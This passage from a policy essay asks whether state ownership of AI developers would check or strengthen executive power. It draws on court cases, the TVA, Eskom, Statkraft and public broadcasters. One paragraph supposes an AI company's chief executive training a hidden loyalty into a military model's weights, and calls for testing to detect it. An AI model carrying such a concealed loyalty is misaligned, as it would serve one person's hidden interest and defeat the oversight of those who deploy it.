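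This is a problem for people who favour several developers. Hadshar and Davidson are right that having more companies means more outsiders who can expose an abuse, but it also makes it easier for the government to find a company willing to help. But the companies' refusals may not be independent of each other. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If employees at several companies object to the same demand, their managers may find it harder to accept.

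A company's refusal also matters more when it has something its rivals cannot match. In February Trump said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy the model, as Judge Lin noted.

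The reply shows that one company cannot stop a government that has good alternatives, but a refusal can still cause delay and alert the public. A capable public model would weaken that influence, because the government would always have an alternative of its own.

### Governments can compel private companies

Another reply to the fourth premise is that ownership doesn't make much difference. A state that can threaten a company with the Defense Production Act, or drive away its customers, may not need to own it. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other companies will have noticed, including some that might otherwise have refused similar demands.

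Still, compulsion worked badly in this case. The government had to act in public, give reasons and defend them before judges, one of whom rejected most of them. A minister can normally instruct his own staff in an afternoon, but Anthropic and the department had not settled their disagreement when the D.C. Circuit ruled in September, seven months after the ultimatum.

The reply will be stronger if the D.C. Circuit's decision survives. Almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the majority's reading of "manipulate" could cover any developer that does. Anthropic argues that the judges turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If the government can exclude a supplier for such refusals, private developers will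 have less freedom to refuse, so public ownership will change less, and it may change almost nothing in a country where no judge dares to rule against the executive.

So this reply holds only where courts are not independent. Critics of state ownership can't assume that keeping a company private protects anyone in an authoritarian state.

### Public bodies have duties that companies lack

Supporters of public ownership can also accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because it follows only if nothing else checks the executive. Constitutional limits on searches and censorship generally bind the state but not private companies, and public records and audit laws could apply to a public developer as well.

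But many of these duties already apply when the government is only a customer. The Department of War must obey surveillance law whether it uses its own model or rents Claude. Public ownership would extend some duties to the developer, which could help citizens find out how the model works or challenge how it treats people. Anthropic, by contrast, had no general duty to explain its terms to the public.

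These duties usually take effect after the harm, and only if someone discovers it. But a developer asked to help compile a secret list of protest organisers could object before the list exists. The reply shows that the conclusion is not inevitable, but legal duties could replace a developer's refusal only if there were a reliable way to discover violations.

### Private owners may want power too

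The conclusion also rests on a comparison with private ownership, which has dangers of its own. Davidson and colleagues worry about the heads of AI companies as well as presidents. A chief executive who trained a secret loyalty into a military model could gain influence over an army without winning a vote. This is more worrying than the backdoor in Michael's memorandum because the loyalty could be stored in the model's weights, so the company would not need access to the model after delivery.

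There was no evidence that Anthropic had done this. The department and outside cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before approving it for use. Such tests might miss a well-hidden loyalty, but the government had good reason to look for one. The company, in turn, had reasons to restrict how the government used the model. Each could therefore check the other to some extent, though neither was accountable to the public for everything it did.

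This reply refutes the claim that private ownership is safe in itself. But the case against state ownership can rest on a weaker claim, that the developer and the executive should be able to resist each other. If a president controlled both, nobody in charge would have much reason to test the model for loyalty to the president. A publicly owned developer could stay independent of the executive only if its managers could refuse the president without losing their jobs.

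## Who appoints and dismisses: evidence from state-owned utilities

Many people who want public AI but distrust ministries propose a public corporation, with a board between its managers and the president. Kim bases the proposal on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company. President Trump's dismissal of three TVA directors in 2025 shows how much protection such a board gives.

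### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) supplies electricity to most of Tennessee and parts of six neighbouring states. The federal government owns all of it, but the TVA funds its power system from customers' bills and borrowing, without annual funding from Congress. The president appoints up to nine part-time directors, with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms. The directors choose the chief executive and need five members for a quorum.

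The TVA's board is less independent than its directors' terms suggest, because a new president can dismiss directors instead of waiting years for their terms to run out. The TVA's founding law does not require the president to give a reason. Franklin Roosevelt dismissed the first chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938, and a federal appeals court upheld his decision.

President Trump dismissed Michelle Moore in late March 2025 and the board's chair, Joe Ritch, a few days later. That left four directors, one short of a quorum. He dismissed a third director, Beth Geer, in June. Utility Dive dates all three dismissals to July, but the board had lost its quorum by early April. The managers could still run the power stations under existing policies, but nobody could approve new policies. The Senate confirmed four of Trump's nominees in December, and they took office on 12 January 2026.

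In February the new board voted unanimously to keep open two large coal plants, Kingston and Cumberland. An earlier board had decided to close them by 2027 and 2028 and replace them with gas plants. The TVA is still building the gas plants, so it will have both coal and gas. Its chief financial officer, Tom Rice, thanked Trump and his National Energy Dominance Council for making this possible.

Rice also gave the board ordinary business reasons, Utility Dive reported. Demand for electricity had risen sharply, and the regulatory outlook for coal had changed. During a winter storm in January, the TVA's coal plants had supplied 14% of the region's power at the peak. A board that Trump had not changed might have found these reasons convincing. The four new directors were too few for a quorum, so at least one director from before the dismissals must have taken part, and nobody voted against the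 decision.

The vote is therefore weak evidence that the directors followed instructions, but better evidence that a president can replace most of a public corporation's board within a year and get the policy he wants without giving an order. Private owners can resist more easily. The administration has ordered several other coal plants to stay open, and some of their owners objected. An owner who objects can challenge the order in court, as Anthropic challenged the Department of War, but at the TVA there was no order to challenge.

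In March Trump signed a memorandum telling the TVA's board to limit every employee's total pay, including bonuses and benefits, to $500,000 a year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Fiscal Responsibility in Compensation Practices*. The limit is meant for new pay arrangements, and applies only if it is consistent with the TVA's annual survey of what comparable employers pay. Because the survey covers private utilities, this condition may let the board exceed the limit. The White House objected that the TVA had paid its chief executives millions of dollars while the president earns $400,000.

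One reply to Lockwood's doubts about hiring is that a public corporation could set its own pay scale. The memorandum weakens that reply, because the TVA had its own pay scale and the president told its board to lower it. The Centre for Future Generations budgeted an average of €500,000 for each employee of its European laboratory, which is more than even the TVA's chief executive could earn under the new limit. A public AI corporation might start with generous salaries, but researchers couldn't be sure the salaries would last beyond the next election.

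### Presidential direction as accountability

On a more favourable reading, Americans elected a president who openly supported coal, and he changed the policy of a public body that had been closing coal plants. If the old directors had kept their seats, voters who disagreed with them could have done little about it for years. The White House presents the pay cap as "restoring accountability to Americans", and many of the TVA's customers would probably agree that its executives earned too much.

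This is close to Bovens's democratic standard. But the TVA's law let Trump dismiss the directors without asking them to explain themselves, so it mainly gave him control over them.

The favourable reading is fairly convincing for a power station, because whether to burn coal is a legitimate political question and anyone can find out whether the plant is running. But if a president's appointees quietly changed what a public AI model refuses to do for the police, voters might not find out before the next election, or ever.

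### The ruling on the Federal Trade Commission

Congress could try to improve on the TVA's founding law by adding removal protection, a rule that officials can lose their posts only for stated causes such as misconduct. The Supreme Court made this much harder on 29 June 2026 with its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Congress had given its five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three.

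Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president. Since no president can enforce the laws alone, he argued, the officials who help must answer to the president, which requires that the president can dismiss them at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection against dismissal on the grounds that the commissioners' work was partly legislative and partly judicial.

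The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said an agency exercises that power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The FTC did this by writing rules that had the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them, and suing them in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees, because the majority made no exception for civil-service protections.

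Roberts argued that this makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame when one person is in charge. He also denied that independent agencies are free of politics, writing that an agency the president cannot direct often becomes more obedient to Congress. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that Congress had created many of these agencies so that people with technical knowledge, usually from both parties, would make the decisions. Both arguments apply to public AI. A commission that the president could not touch might still try to please the senators who confirm its members, but those senators would disagree with each other and do not command the police.

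When the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that provision and leaves the rest of the law in place. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Court did not decide whether to do so for the FTC. If the Court took its usual approach to a public AI body, the body would keep all its powers and lose only its independence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress would find it difficult to take that power back, because the president could veto the bill.

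### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, however, the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, while she contested her dismissal. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. The board's seven governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause".

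The Court held that before dismissing a governor, a president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond, and set a deadline. Judges can then review the decision. The cause must show that the governor is unfit for the post, and wanting a more agreeable replacement is not enough. The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was true or whether it would justify dismissing her.

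The majority upheld this protection because of its history. In 1791 Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, which the government partly owned but did not run. The Second Bank followed in 1816. The president did not fully control either bank, and the Court saw the Federal Reserve as their successor. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far. AI has no obvious precedent from the 1790s, and the report suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding period when other officials claim protection.

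Congress could not easily get around this by giving the Federal Reserve an AI model to run, because the Supreme Court warned in a footnote that it was not approving new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The two rulings also left several questions open, including the status of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court and, most important for the Sanders bill, the status of officials whose work involves no executive power.

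### Is voting shares executive power?

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced his bill eleven days before these rulings. His office says an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The bill's limit on dismissing commissioners may be unconstitutional if voting shares counts as executive power, which no court has decided.

Sanders's supporters can argue that the commission would be an investor. The FTC can bind a company with a rule or ask a court to fine it, and a shareholder can do neither. A company breaks no law when its managers lose a shareholder vote. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress sometimes creates bodies with no governmental power, citing the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. A commission that only voted shares might also count as such a body.

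The opposing argument seems stronger. Companies would hand over the shares because a tax law forced them to, and the commission would vote those shares to pursue five goals Congress had chosen. In *Slaughter* the Court repeated its earlier view that interpreting a law to implement Congress's mandate is the essence of executing it. It also discussed the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which bought back government debt. That commission is one of the closest early parallels to Sanders's because it managed public money in a financial market. Most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could dismiss. The Chief Justice and the Vice President also served on it, and the Court thought the president could have removed even them from the commission.

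The government owned part of the First Bank, but the bank's directors answered only to the private stockholders. Alexander Hamilton, who designed the bank, wanted private directors because he thought they would resist political temptations. The Sanders bill would instead use public shares to choose directors. The bank is a better precedent for Kalash's passive fund, which would have few votes or none, than for the Sanders bill.

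A public corporation that ran a chatbot would have a similar problem if Congress protected its board from dismissal. Its lawyers could argue that it provides a service and regulates nobody. However, *Slaughter* relies heavily on a 1926 case in which the Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, at will, and delivering the mail is also a service.

### From one president to every company

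If the courts strike out the commissioners' protection from dismissal but leave the rest of the law in place, the president could gain control of the public's shares. For example, a new president might want AI companies to let the police use their models to list protest organisers, when only three of the seven commissioners agree.

The president dismisses one of the four. The leaders of Congress belong to the president's party, so they put forward candidates who share the president's view, and the Senate confirms one of them. The president now has four votes out of seven. The bill's limit of four members from one party does not prevent this, because four is a majority. Reserving seats for people with particular backgrounds does not help much either. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) lists AI safety and privacy among those backgrounds, but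 a president can look for a privacy expert who also favours the list.

The four commissioners then outvote the other three and decide how the fund votes all its shares. At the next round of shareholder meetings, the fund casts half of the possible votes at OpenAI, Anthropic and every other company the bill covers, which is usually enough to elect the directors. The new directors tell each chief executive to allow the use or leave, and the engineers rewrite the behaviour specification. This might take a year or more, and a company could sue, arguing that the commission was coordinating competitors. But no law has to change, and the president never has to contact a company.

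If the opposing party controls the Senate, the president can still dismiss commissioners but may not be able to replace them. The table shows how many changes the president would need to make in each case, assuming a majority of the remaining members can decide.

| Commissioners who already agree with the president | Replacements needed if the Senate cooperates | Dismissals needed if the Senate confirms nobody |
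|---|---|---|
| Three | One | Two, leaving a majority of three to two |
| Two | Two | Four, leaving a majority of two to one |
| One | Three | Six, leaving one commissioner |
| None | Four | Impossible |

If at least four members had to take part, only the case in the first row of the table would be possible without the Senate's help. But a president who preferred the companies' existing managers might choose to leave the commission without a quorum, as the TVA was for most of 2025. The fund could not then vote its shares, so the private shareholders would choose the directors.

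A president might need even fewer dismissals, because a commissioner who had seen a colleague lose a seat over one vote would have reason to be careful about the next. In *Cook* the Supreme Court likewise recognised that fear of dismissal would affect how Federal Reserve governors vote. Sanders's office complains that fewer than a dozen "Big Tech oligarchs" now decide the future of AI, but his bill could leave that decision to the president alone if the president can dismiss commissioners at will.

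This is the worst case. The Senate might refuse to confirm an obvious loyalist, directors might resign publicly, and surveillance law would still apply to the police. A president who respected the commission would leave it alone. Still, the bill's supporters cannot count on its protection against removal.

### How outsiders captured Eskom

People around a South African president gained influence over appointments at Eskom, the wholly state-owned company that produces most of the country's electricity. In 2015 the minister of public enterprises appointed Eskom's directors with the cabinet's approval.

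A judicial commission under Judge Raymond Zondo investigated "state capture", the use of state bodies to serve private interests. In 2022 it reported that the Gupta brothers, businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma, had gained control of Eskom through its appointments. In March 2015 Zuma met Eskom's chair at his official residence in Durban, where those present discussed suspending senior executives. Three days later the board suspended four of them, including the chief executive. An executive from another state company, whom the commission linked to the Guptas, soon took over as acting chief executive.

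The commission also examined Eskom's later dealings with Tegeta, a coal company the Guptas controlled. In April 2016, while Tegeta was trying to buy a mine that supplied one of Eskom's power stations, Eskom agreed to pay Tegeta about 660 million rand in advance for coal. The money helped Tegeta complete the purchase. The commission recommended criminal investigations of several former directors and executives. Zuma and the Guptas have denied wrongdoing.

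Eskom had a board, auditors and a parliament that could question the minister, but none of them prevented this. It came to light largely because of journalists, witnesses from inside the government, and the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, who was an independent ombudsman. In 2016 Madonsela ordered Zuma to set up the inquiry and required the chief justice to choose its judge. Otherwise Zuma, as president, could have picked the person who would investigate him. He fought the order in court and lost.

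The TVA's directors changed a public policy openly, whereas private businessmen used Eskom, a state company, for their own profit. A president's friends might want to do the same with a state-owned AI model, because it would give them access to confidential documents and influence over what officials read, which could be worth more than a coal contract.

### Statkraft and the OECD guidelines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, last revised its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* in 2024. They are not binding, but they describe fairly well what a careful state owner should do. The state should publish what it wants from a company and then leave the managers to run it. It should separate the officials who act as owner from those who regulate the industry. It should choose directors on merit through an open process and keep ministers off the board.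 The board should choose the chief executive and be able to dismiss them.

Norway's Statkraft, a large hydropower producer, comes close to this. The state owns all of it through the trade ministry, while a different ministry handles energy policy. The minister can give the company binding instructions only at a formal general meeting. The board chooses the chief executive. Employees elect a third of the directors, and the minister cannot replace them. Norway's auditor general reports to parliament on how the minister uses the state's powers as owner.

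When electricity prices soared in 2021 and 2022, Norwegian ministers came under heavy pressure to act. The government relied mainly on household subsidies and on tax rules that applied to all hydropower producers, not just the one it owned. This approach is consistent with the guidelines, although ministers may also have made their wishes known in private.

Statkraft is not entirely free of politics. In 2016 the state appointed Thorhild Widvey as the company's chair. She was a former energy minister from the governing Conservative Party and had been culture minister until December 2015. She knew the industry, but an open search might not have ended with a recent cabinet minister as chair.

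The table compares Statkraft with the other three institutions.

| | TVA | Eskom in 2015 | Statkraft | Federal Reserve Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the board | The president, with the Senate's consent | The minister, with the cabinet's approval | The minister; employees elect a third | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| When the government can dismiss members | At any time, without a reason | At a shareholders' meeting, without proving misconduct | At a general meeting, without a reason, except for the employees' directors | Only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond |
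| Who acts as owner and who makes energy policy | The president directs both | Separate ministries | Separate ministries | Does not apply |
| How the government changed the company's course | Dismissed three directors and appointed four | Private meetings about executives | General laws and subsidies, as far as the public record shows | Tried to dismiss a governor; the courts kept her in office |

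At both Statkraft and Eskom, a minister chose most of the board and could replace those directors without proving misconduct, while a separate ministry handled energy. The two companies differed mostly in how ministers chose directors and whether the government kept to the formal channels. The Zondo Commission accordingly recommended that a standing committee, independent of ministers, select candidates for the boards of state companies.

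The other difference is how easily parliament could remove the politicians in charge. A Norwegian minister who abused Statkraft could lose office in a vote of no confidence, and many Norwegian governments have lacked a parliamentary majority. Zuma's party had a large majority and protected him in several such votes. An American president does not need the confidence of Congress, so the United States could copy Statkraft's rules and still lack one of the checks that make them work.

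## Who funds and who edits: evidence from public broadcasting

Public broadcasters are a closer precedent for a public chatbot than power companies are, because a chatbot would answer questions about elections, wars and ministers. The TVA's new directors could keep coal plants open, but they had no influence over what Americans read about coal. Public broadcasters produce speech, and politicians usually choose their boards and decide their funding. Some broadcasters have embarrassed governments for decades, while others have broadcast whatever the governing party wanted.

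Hanretty (2009) tried to explain this difference in *The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* by comparing broadcasters in democracies, first statistically and then through the histories of six of them.

### A score for independence

Nobody can reconstruct the daily decisions of hundreds of journalists, so Hanretty measured how long chief executives kept their jobs, a method that economists had used for central banks. Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive lasts. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which a new chief executive arrives within six months. The score combines them:

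independence = 1 − (turnover + vulnerability) / 2

Suppose a broadcaster's chief executives last five years on average, and one in four changes of government is followed by a new chief executive within six months. Turnover is 0.2 and vulnerability is 0.25, so the broadcaster scores about 0.78. If its chief executives lasted two years on average, and three in four changes of government were followed by a new chief executive within six months, it would score about 0.38.

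Hanretty calculated the score for 34 broadcasters, using data on 266 chief executives. He counted Italy's Rai and France Télévision twice each because the laws governing them had changed, making 36 cases in total. Switzerland's broadcaster had the highest score, 0.96, and Bulgaria's national television had the lowest, 0.27. The BBC scored 0.89, and Hungary's MTV, where no director-general had ever served a full term, scored 0.36. The scores roughly match opinion polls. In one survey, 42% of British respondents thought the BBC was independent of the government, while in an older Italian survey 4% placed Rai outside politics.

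### What legal protection adds

Hanretty expected a broadcaster's independence to depend on the law and on the country's news market. He scored each broadcaster's legal protection from 0 to 1, based on factors such as how long its managers serve, who appoints them, when they can be dismissed, and who controls the money. He measured the news market by newspaper circulation per 1,000 people in 1975. He reasoned that a large press produces professional journalists with common standards, and that politicians gain less by interfering with news that would be much the same whoever wrote it.

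His preferred equation, using the natural logarithm of circulation, is:

predicted independence = −0.126 + 0.411 × legal protection + 0.125 × ln(circulation)

In formerly communist countries, where the old regimes had inflated newspaper circulation, the last coefficient drops to 0.087. The equation explains a little over half of the variation between broadcasters, and two rival explanations, polarised parties and a politicised civil service, added little to that. The table shows the size of the effects.

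| Change | Predicted rise in the independence score |
|---|---|
| From the weakest legal protection observed (0.15) to the strongest (0.82) | 0.28 |
| Spain's 2006 reform, which raised legal protection from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Newspaper circulation doubles | 0.09 |
| Newspaper circulation doubles in a formerly communist country | 0.06 |

The effect in the first row is roughly as large as the difference between Romania's broadcaster and Norway's, so good laws seem to matter a lot. But Hanretty was too optimistic about them. He predicted that Spain's reform would raise its broadcaster's score from 0.49 to 0.78, more than twice the rise his own coefficient supports. Governments of both main parties have since rewritten the appointment rules by decree, in 2012 and 2024, to make it easier for a parliamentary majority to choose the board.

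Where parliaments chose most of the board, 41% of members had a background in party politics, compared with 32% where governments chose. This result contradicted his theory, which predicted that boards would be less partisan when more politicians had to agree on the members. Parties in parliament tended to share out the seats. British governments often appointed opponents. Of the 22 politically active people who joined the BBC's board under Conservative governments, eleven had been active for Labour and eight for the Conservatives.

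This is a reason to worry about the Sanders bill, which relies on congressional leaders to supply lists of candidates. It does not show that presidents would choose better, because the British result depended on governments willing to appoint their opponents.

### Rules that answer a minister's complaint

The histories of public broadcasting in Britain, Sweden, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Spain suggest that journalists protect themselves partly by following written rules. When a politician complains about a programme, managers can show that the journalist followed the rules.

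Irish politicians once objected that a broadcaster had broken an agreement with the political parties by inviting the head of a farmers' association onto a programme. The managers showed that the agreement covered only politicians, and the complaint failed. In Sweden, the broadcaster openly adopted the ethical rules of a journalists' association and used them to persuade parliament not to legislate.

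Denmark's broadcaster was slower to write rules. The law required its programmes to be *alsidig*, or many-sided, but nobody defined the word. Some politicians on the left thought it meant seeking out every strand of opinion, while a prominent critic of the broadcaster wanted views to get airtime in proportion to their popularity. In 2003 the culture minister wrote to the board's chairman about "extremely one-sided" coverage of the Iraq war, and said a colleague wanted to privatise the broadcaster.

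Rules also need managers who stay long enough to enforce them. In the 1990s, a reforming board at Rai wanted a new style of journalism but lasted only a year, so journalists had little reason to adopt habits that the next board might punish.

Good editorial rules do not always protect a broadcaster. The BBC defended its reporting on the case for invading Iraq by citing its editorial guidelines. Hanretty thinks this defence might have worked, but a judicial inquiry under Lord Hutton then examined the reporting more closely, and the BBC's chair and director-general both resigned.

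### What the score misses

A chief executive may keep the job for many years by doing what every government wants. Hanretty doubts this was common, since only twelve of the 266 chief executives lasted more than twelve years, but his own cases show that the score can mislead. Rai's score fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a reform in 1993, although Hanretty concludes that the broadcaster became more independent. Before the reform, the political parties controlled hiring, so they had less need to replace the chief executive.

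The six-month limit creates other errors. After Silvio Berlusconi won the Italian election of 2001, his government had to wait nine months for the old board's term to end, so the changes that followed came too late to count.

The effect of legal protection is also less certain than the equation suggests, because it was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level when Hanretty included all his explanations at once. Countries whose politicians already respect journalists may also be more willing to pass protective laws, so political culture may account for part of the effect. The histories help with this problem, but Hanretty admits that Sweden is the only strong example of a broadcaster borrowing its rules from professional journalists.

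His study is therefore reasonable evidence that laws and professional habits both help protect a public broadcaster. It cannot show how much a particular law would protect one, especially when a government is determined to change that law.

### The BBC's charter and licence fee

The BBC operates under a royal charter, which the government normally renews about every ten years. Most of its money comes from a licence fee, which households must pay to watch live television on any channel or to use the BBC's streaming service. The fee is now £180 a year and will rise with inflation until the charter expires at the end of 2027, according to LBC's *What are the TV Licence rules for streaming?*.

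Under this arrangement, the BBC doesn't have to negotiate its funding with the Treasury every year. Hanretty's index gives the maximum funding score to a fee that rises automatically and zero to an annual grant from parliament. A public AI agency that depended on annual appropriations would also score zero.

But ministers still set the terms of each settlement. In 2015 the government made the BBC responsible for the cost of free licences for people over 75. In 2022 it froze the licence fee for two years, and inflation soon exceeded 10%. The freeze shows that a government can sharply cut a broadcaster's real income without mentioning its programmes. It is not proof of retaliation, since the culture secretary said she wanted to help households with the cost of living.

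Ministers also effectively choose the BBC's chair and up to four other members of its fourteen-member board, and the board chooses the director-general. In October 2026 a House of Commons committee called for an end to political appointments to the board (UK Parliament, *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). The MPs also want a permanent charter, because renewal every ten years creates "an avoidable opportunity for political interference" (quoted in Cooper-Fiske, *MPs recommend BBC charter renewal scrapped and licence fee extended beyond TV*).

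A permanent BBC charter would remove the deadline that gives ministers their best chance to bargain, but also a regular opportunity for the public to reconsider what the BBC is for. More than 110,000 people and organisations responded to the current review, according to *BBC Charter Review* by the campaign group British Broadcasting Challenge.

Another weakness of the fee is that it depends on people's willingness to pay. The BBC told the committee that 94% of households use its services but only 80% pay. It has lost £1.2–1.3 billion in fee income over the past decade, and 40% of the loss came from fewer households paying. LBC describes a reported proposal to extend the fee to subscribers to streaming services and cut it to £150. *PM says BBC licence fee must be 'fair to everyone'* (Hibbs, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided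 how to change the fee. A petition prompted by the streaming proposal had about 600,000 signatures.

A fee like the BBC's licence fee would protect public AI from annual budget negotiations. However, the BBC built its audience when it had few competitors, and households would probably resent a compulsory charge for a new chatbot when private companies offer free ones.

### Germany limits politicians to a third of the seats

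Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further than any British institution in protecting broadcasters from politicians. The most important case arose from a 2009 dispute at ZDF, a national television broadcaster. The director-general wanted to keep Nikolaus Brender as editor-in-chief, but the contract needed a three-fifths majority on ZDF's administrative board. Conservative politicians on the board opposed Brender, and he lost his post.

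Two German states challenged the treaty that governed the public broadcaster ZDF, and in March 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled it unconstitutional. Under the ruling, people with close links to the state, such as ministers, members of parliament and mayors, may hold no more than a third of the seats on a public broadcaster's supervisory bodies. Governments may not have a decisive influence on who fills the other seats. Members must be free from instructions, and nobody may dismiss them without good reason.

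State-linked members once held about 44% of the 77 seats on ZDF's television council. Voting together, they would have needed only about five other votes for a simple majority. The states later reduced the council to 60 members, at most 20 of them state-linked, and those 20 would need eleven other votes.

The ruling makes it harder for politicians to control a broadcaster but does not keep them out. Members of ZDF's council still meet in informal groups associated with the two main political camps, and some representatives of churches, unions and business associations have party loyalties too. One judge, Andreas Paulus, dissented because he wanted to exclude state representatives almost entirely.

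Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also protects public broadcasters' funding. An independent commission calculates how much the broadcasters need, and the state parliaments must approve the resulting household charge. In 2020 Saxony-Anhalt refused to approve a rise from €17.50 to €18.36 a month, which blocked it everywhere because all sixteen states had to agree. The court ruled in 2021 that this violated the broadcasters' constitutional freedom, and ordered the increase itself. The next recommended increase was due in January 2025, but the states withheld it, and the broadcasters went back to court.

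### Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act

The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 made some of these ideas law across the European Union. Article 5, which has applied since August 2025, requires governments to choose the heads of public broadcasters through open procedures, using criteria that national law sets out in advance. Their terms must be long enough for them to act independently. A government may dismiss a head early only in exceptional cases, when the person no longer meets the conditions for doing the job, and must provide notice, reasons and access to a court.

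Funding must be adequate, sustainable and predictable, and must follow criteria that the law sets in advance. Each country must also have an independent body, or another mechanism free of government influence, that checks compliance and publishes its findings.

These rules cover the two main ways politicians put pressure on broadcasters, but they are slow to enforce. A new board can change a newsroom in a week, whereas a European Commission case against a government at the EU's Court of Justice can take years.

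A government can also remove a public broadcaster's head by abolishing the broadcaster. In 2024, before Article 5 of the European Media Freedom Act applied, Slovakia's parliament replaced the public broadcaster RTVS with a new one, STVR, and so ended the director-general's term three years early. Article 5 should make this harder to defend in court, because a judge could treat the abolition as a disguised dismissal. Article 5 probably does not cover a public chatbot, since it was drafted with radio and television in mind.

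### How Poland's broadcaster changed hands twice

Telewizja Polska (TVP), Poland's public television broadcaster, scored 0.75 in Hanretty's study, a respectable result for a formerly communist country. But the Law and Justice party won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015, and at the end of that year parliament passed a short law that ended the terms of TVP's managers and let the treasury minister appoint new ones. The minister chose Jacek Kurski, a former Law and Justice politician.

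More than 200 journalists at public radio and television resigned or lost their jobs within about a year. In 2016 parliament gave the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, where the governing party had a majority. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled that year that parliament had wrongly bypassed the broadcasting regulator named in the constitution, but the new council kept its power. International observers concluded that TVP had acted as a campaign vehicle for the incumbent in Poland's 2020 presidential election.

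Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023. The new government could not easily repeal the media laws, because President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto any bill. So on 19 December the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, used ordinary company law to dismiss the managers of TVP on behalf of the state, its only shareholder. The next day TVP's news channel went off the air, and Law and Justice politicians occupied parts of TVP's buildings in protest.

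Duda then vetoed a bill that included three billion zlotys for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting TVP, Polish Radio and the state news agency into liquidation. This is a procedure for closing companies, but it let him appoint liquidators to run all three. Human-rights lawyers who had criticised the old TVP also questioned whether these steps were legal. The broadcasters kept working, but two years later they were still formally in liquidation. Parliament had not enacted a new system for appointing their managers.

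The December 2023 repair improved TVP's news, which had been extremely biased, but it also gave any later culture minister who controls the shares a precedent to cite and a method to copy. Article 5 would have made the first takeover harder, but it would also have protected Kurski's successors from a quick dismissal. Lawmakers who want to protect the managers of a public AI model face the same difficulty, because a rule that makes good managers hard to dismiss also protects bad ones.

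### The end of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting

Few American public stations depended on a single politician's appointees for their programmes. In 1967 Congress set up the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) as a private non-profit corporation. The CPB distributed federal money to local stations and to the national networks, including National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS). The president appointed its board, but the law barred federal officials from exercising "any direction, supervision, or control" over the CPB or its grantees.

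*National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how this protection failed. On 1 May 2025 President Trump ordered the CPB and every federal agency to stop funding NPR and PBS, directly or indirectly, because he considered their news coverage biased. He also asked Congress to withdraw the CPB's money, and in July Congress cancelled about $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two financial years.

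Congress traditionally funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) two years ahead to make retaliation harder. But advance funding doesn't stop a legislature from cancelling money it has already approved, and the Senate voted to do so by just 51 to 48.

The CPB then planned to give a new organisation, instead of NPR, a grant for distributing radio programmes by satellite. NPR argued that the CPB was complying with the president's order. After Judge Randolph Moss indicated that he tended to agree with NPR, the two sides settled, and the CPB paid NPR more than $35 million. If NPR was right, the CPB had started to pass on the political pressure it existed to shield broadcasters from.

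Forrester (2026) reported in *Trump's PBS defunding ruled unlawful* that the CPB's board voted on 5 January 2026 to dissolve the corporation. It ceased to exist on 28 February, according to the case summary *Public Broadcasting Service v. Trump* by Petrillo, Opheim and Ligon (2025).

On 31 March Moss ruled that the president's order violated the First Amendment because it punished NPR and PBS for their views. He permanently barred federal agencies from carrying it out. The White House called the ruling ridiculous and predicted "ultimate victory", but the government did not appeal, according to ACLU of DC's *National Public Radio v. Trump & Public Broadcasting System v. Trump*.

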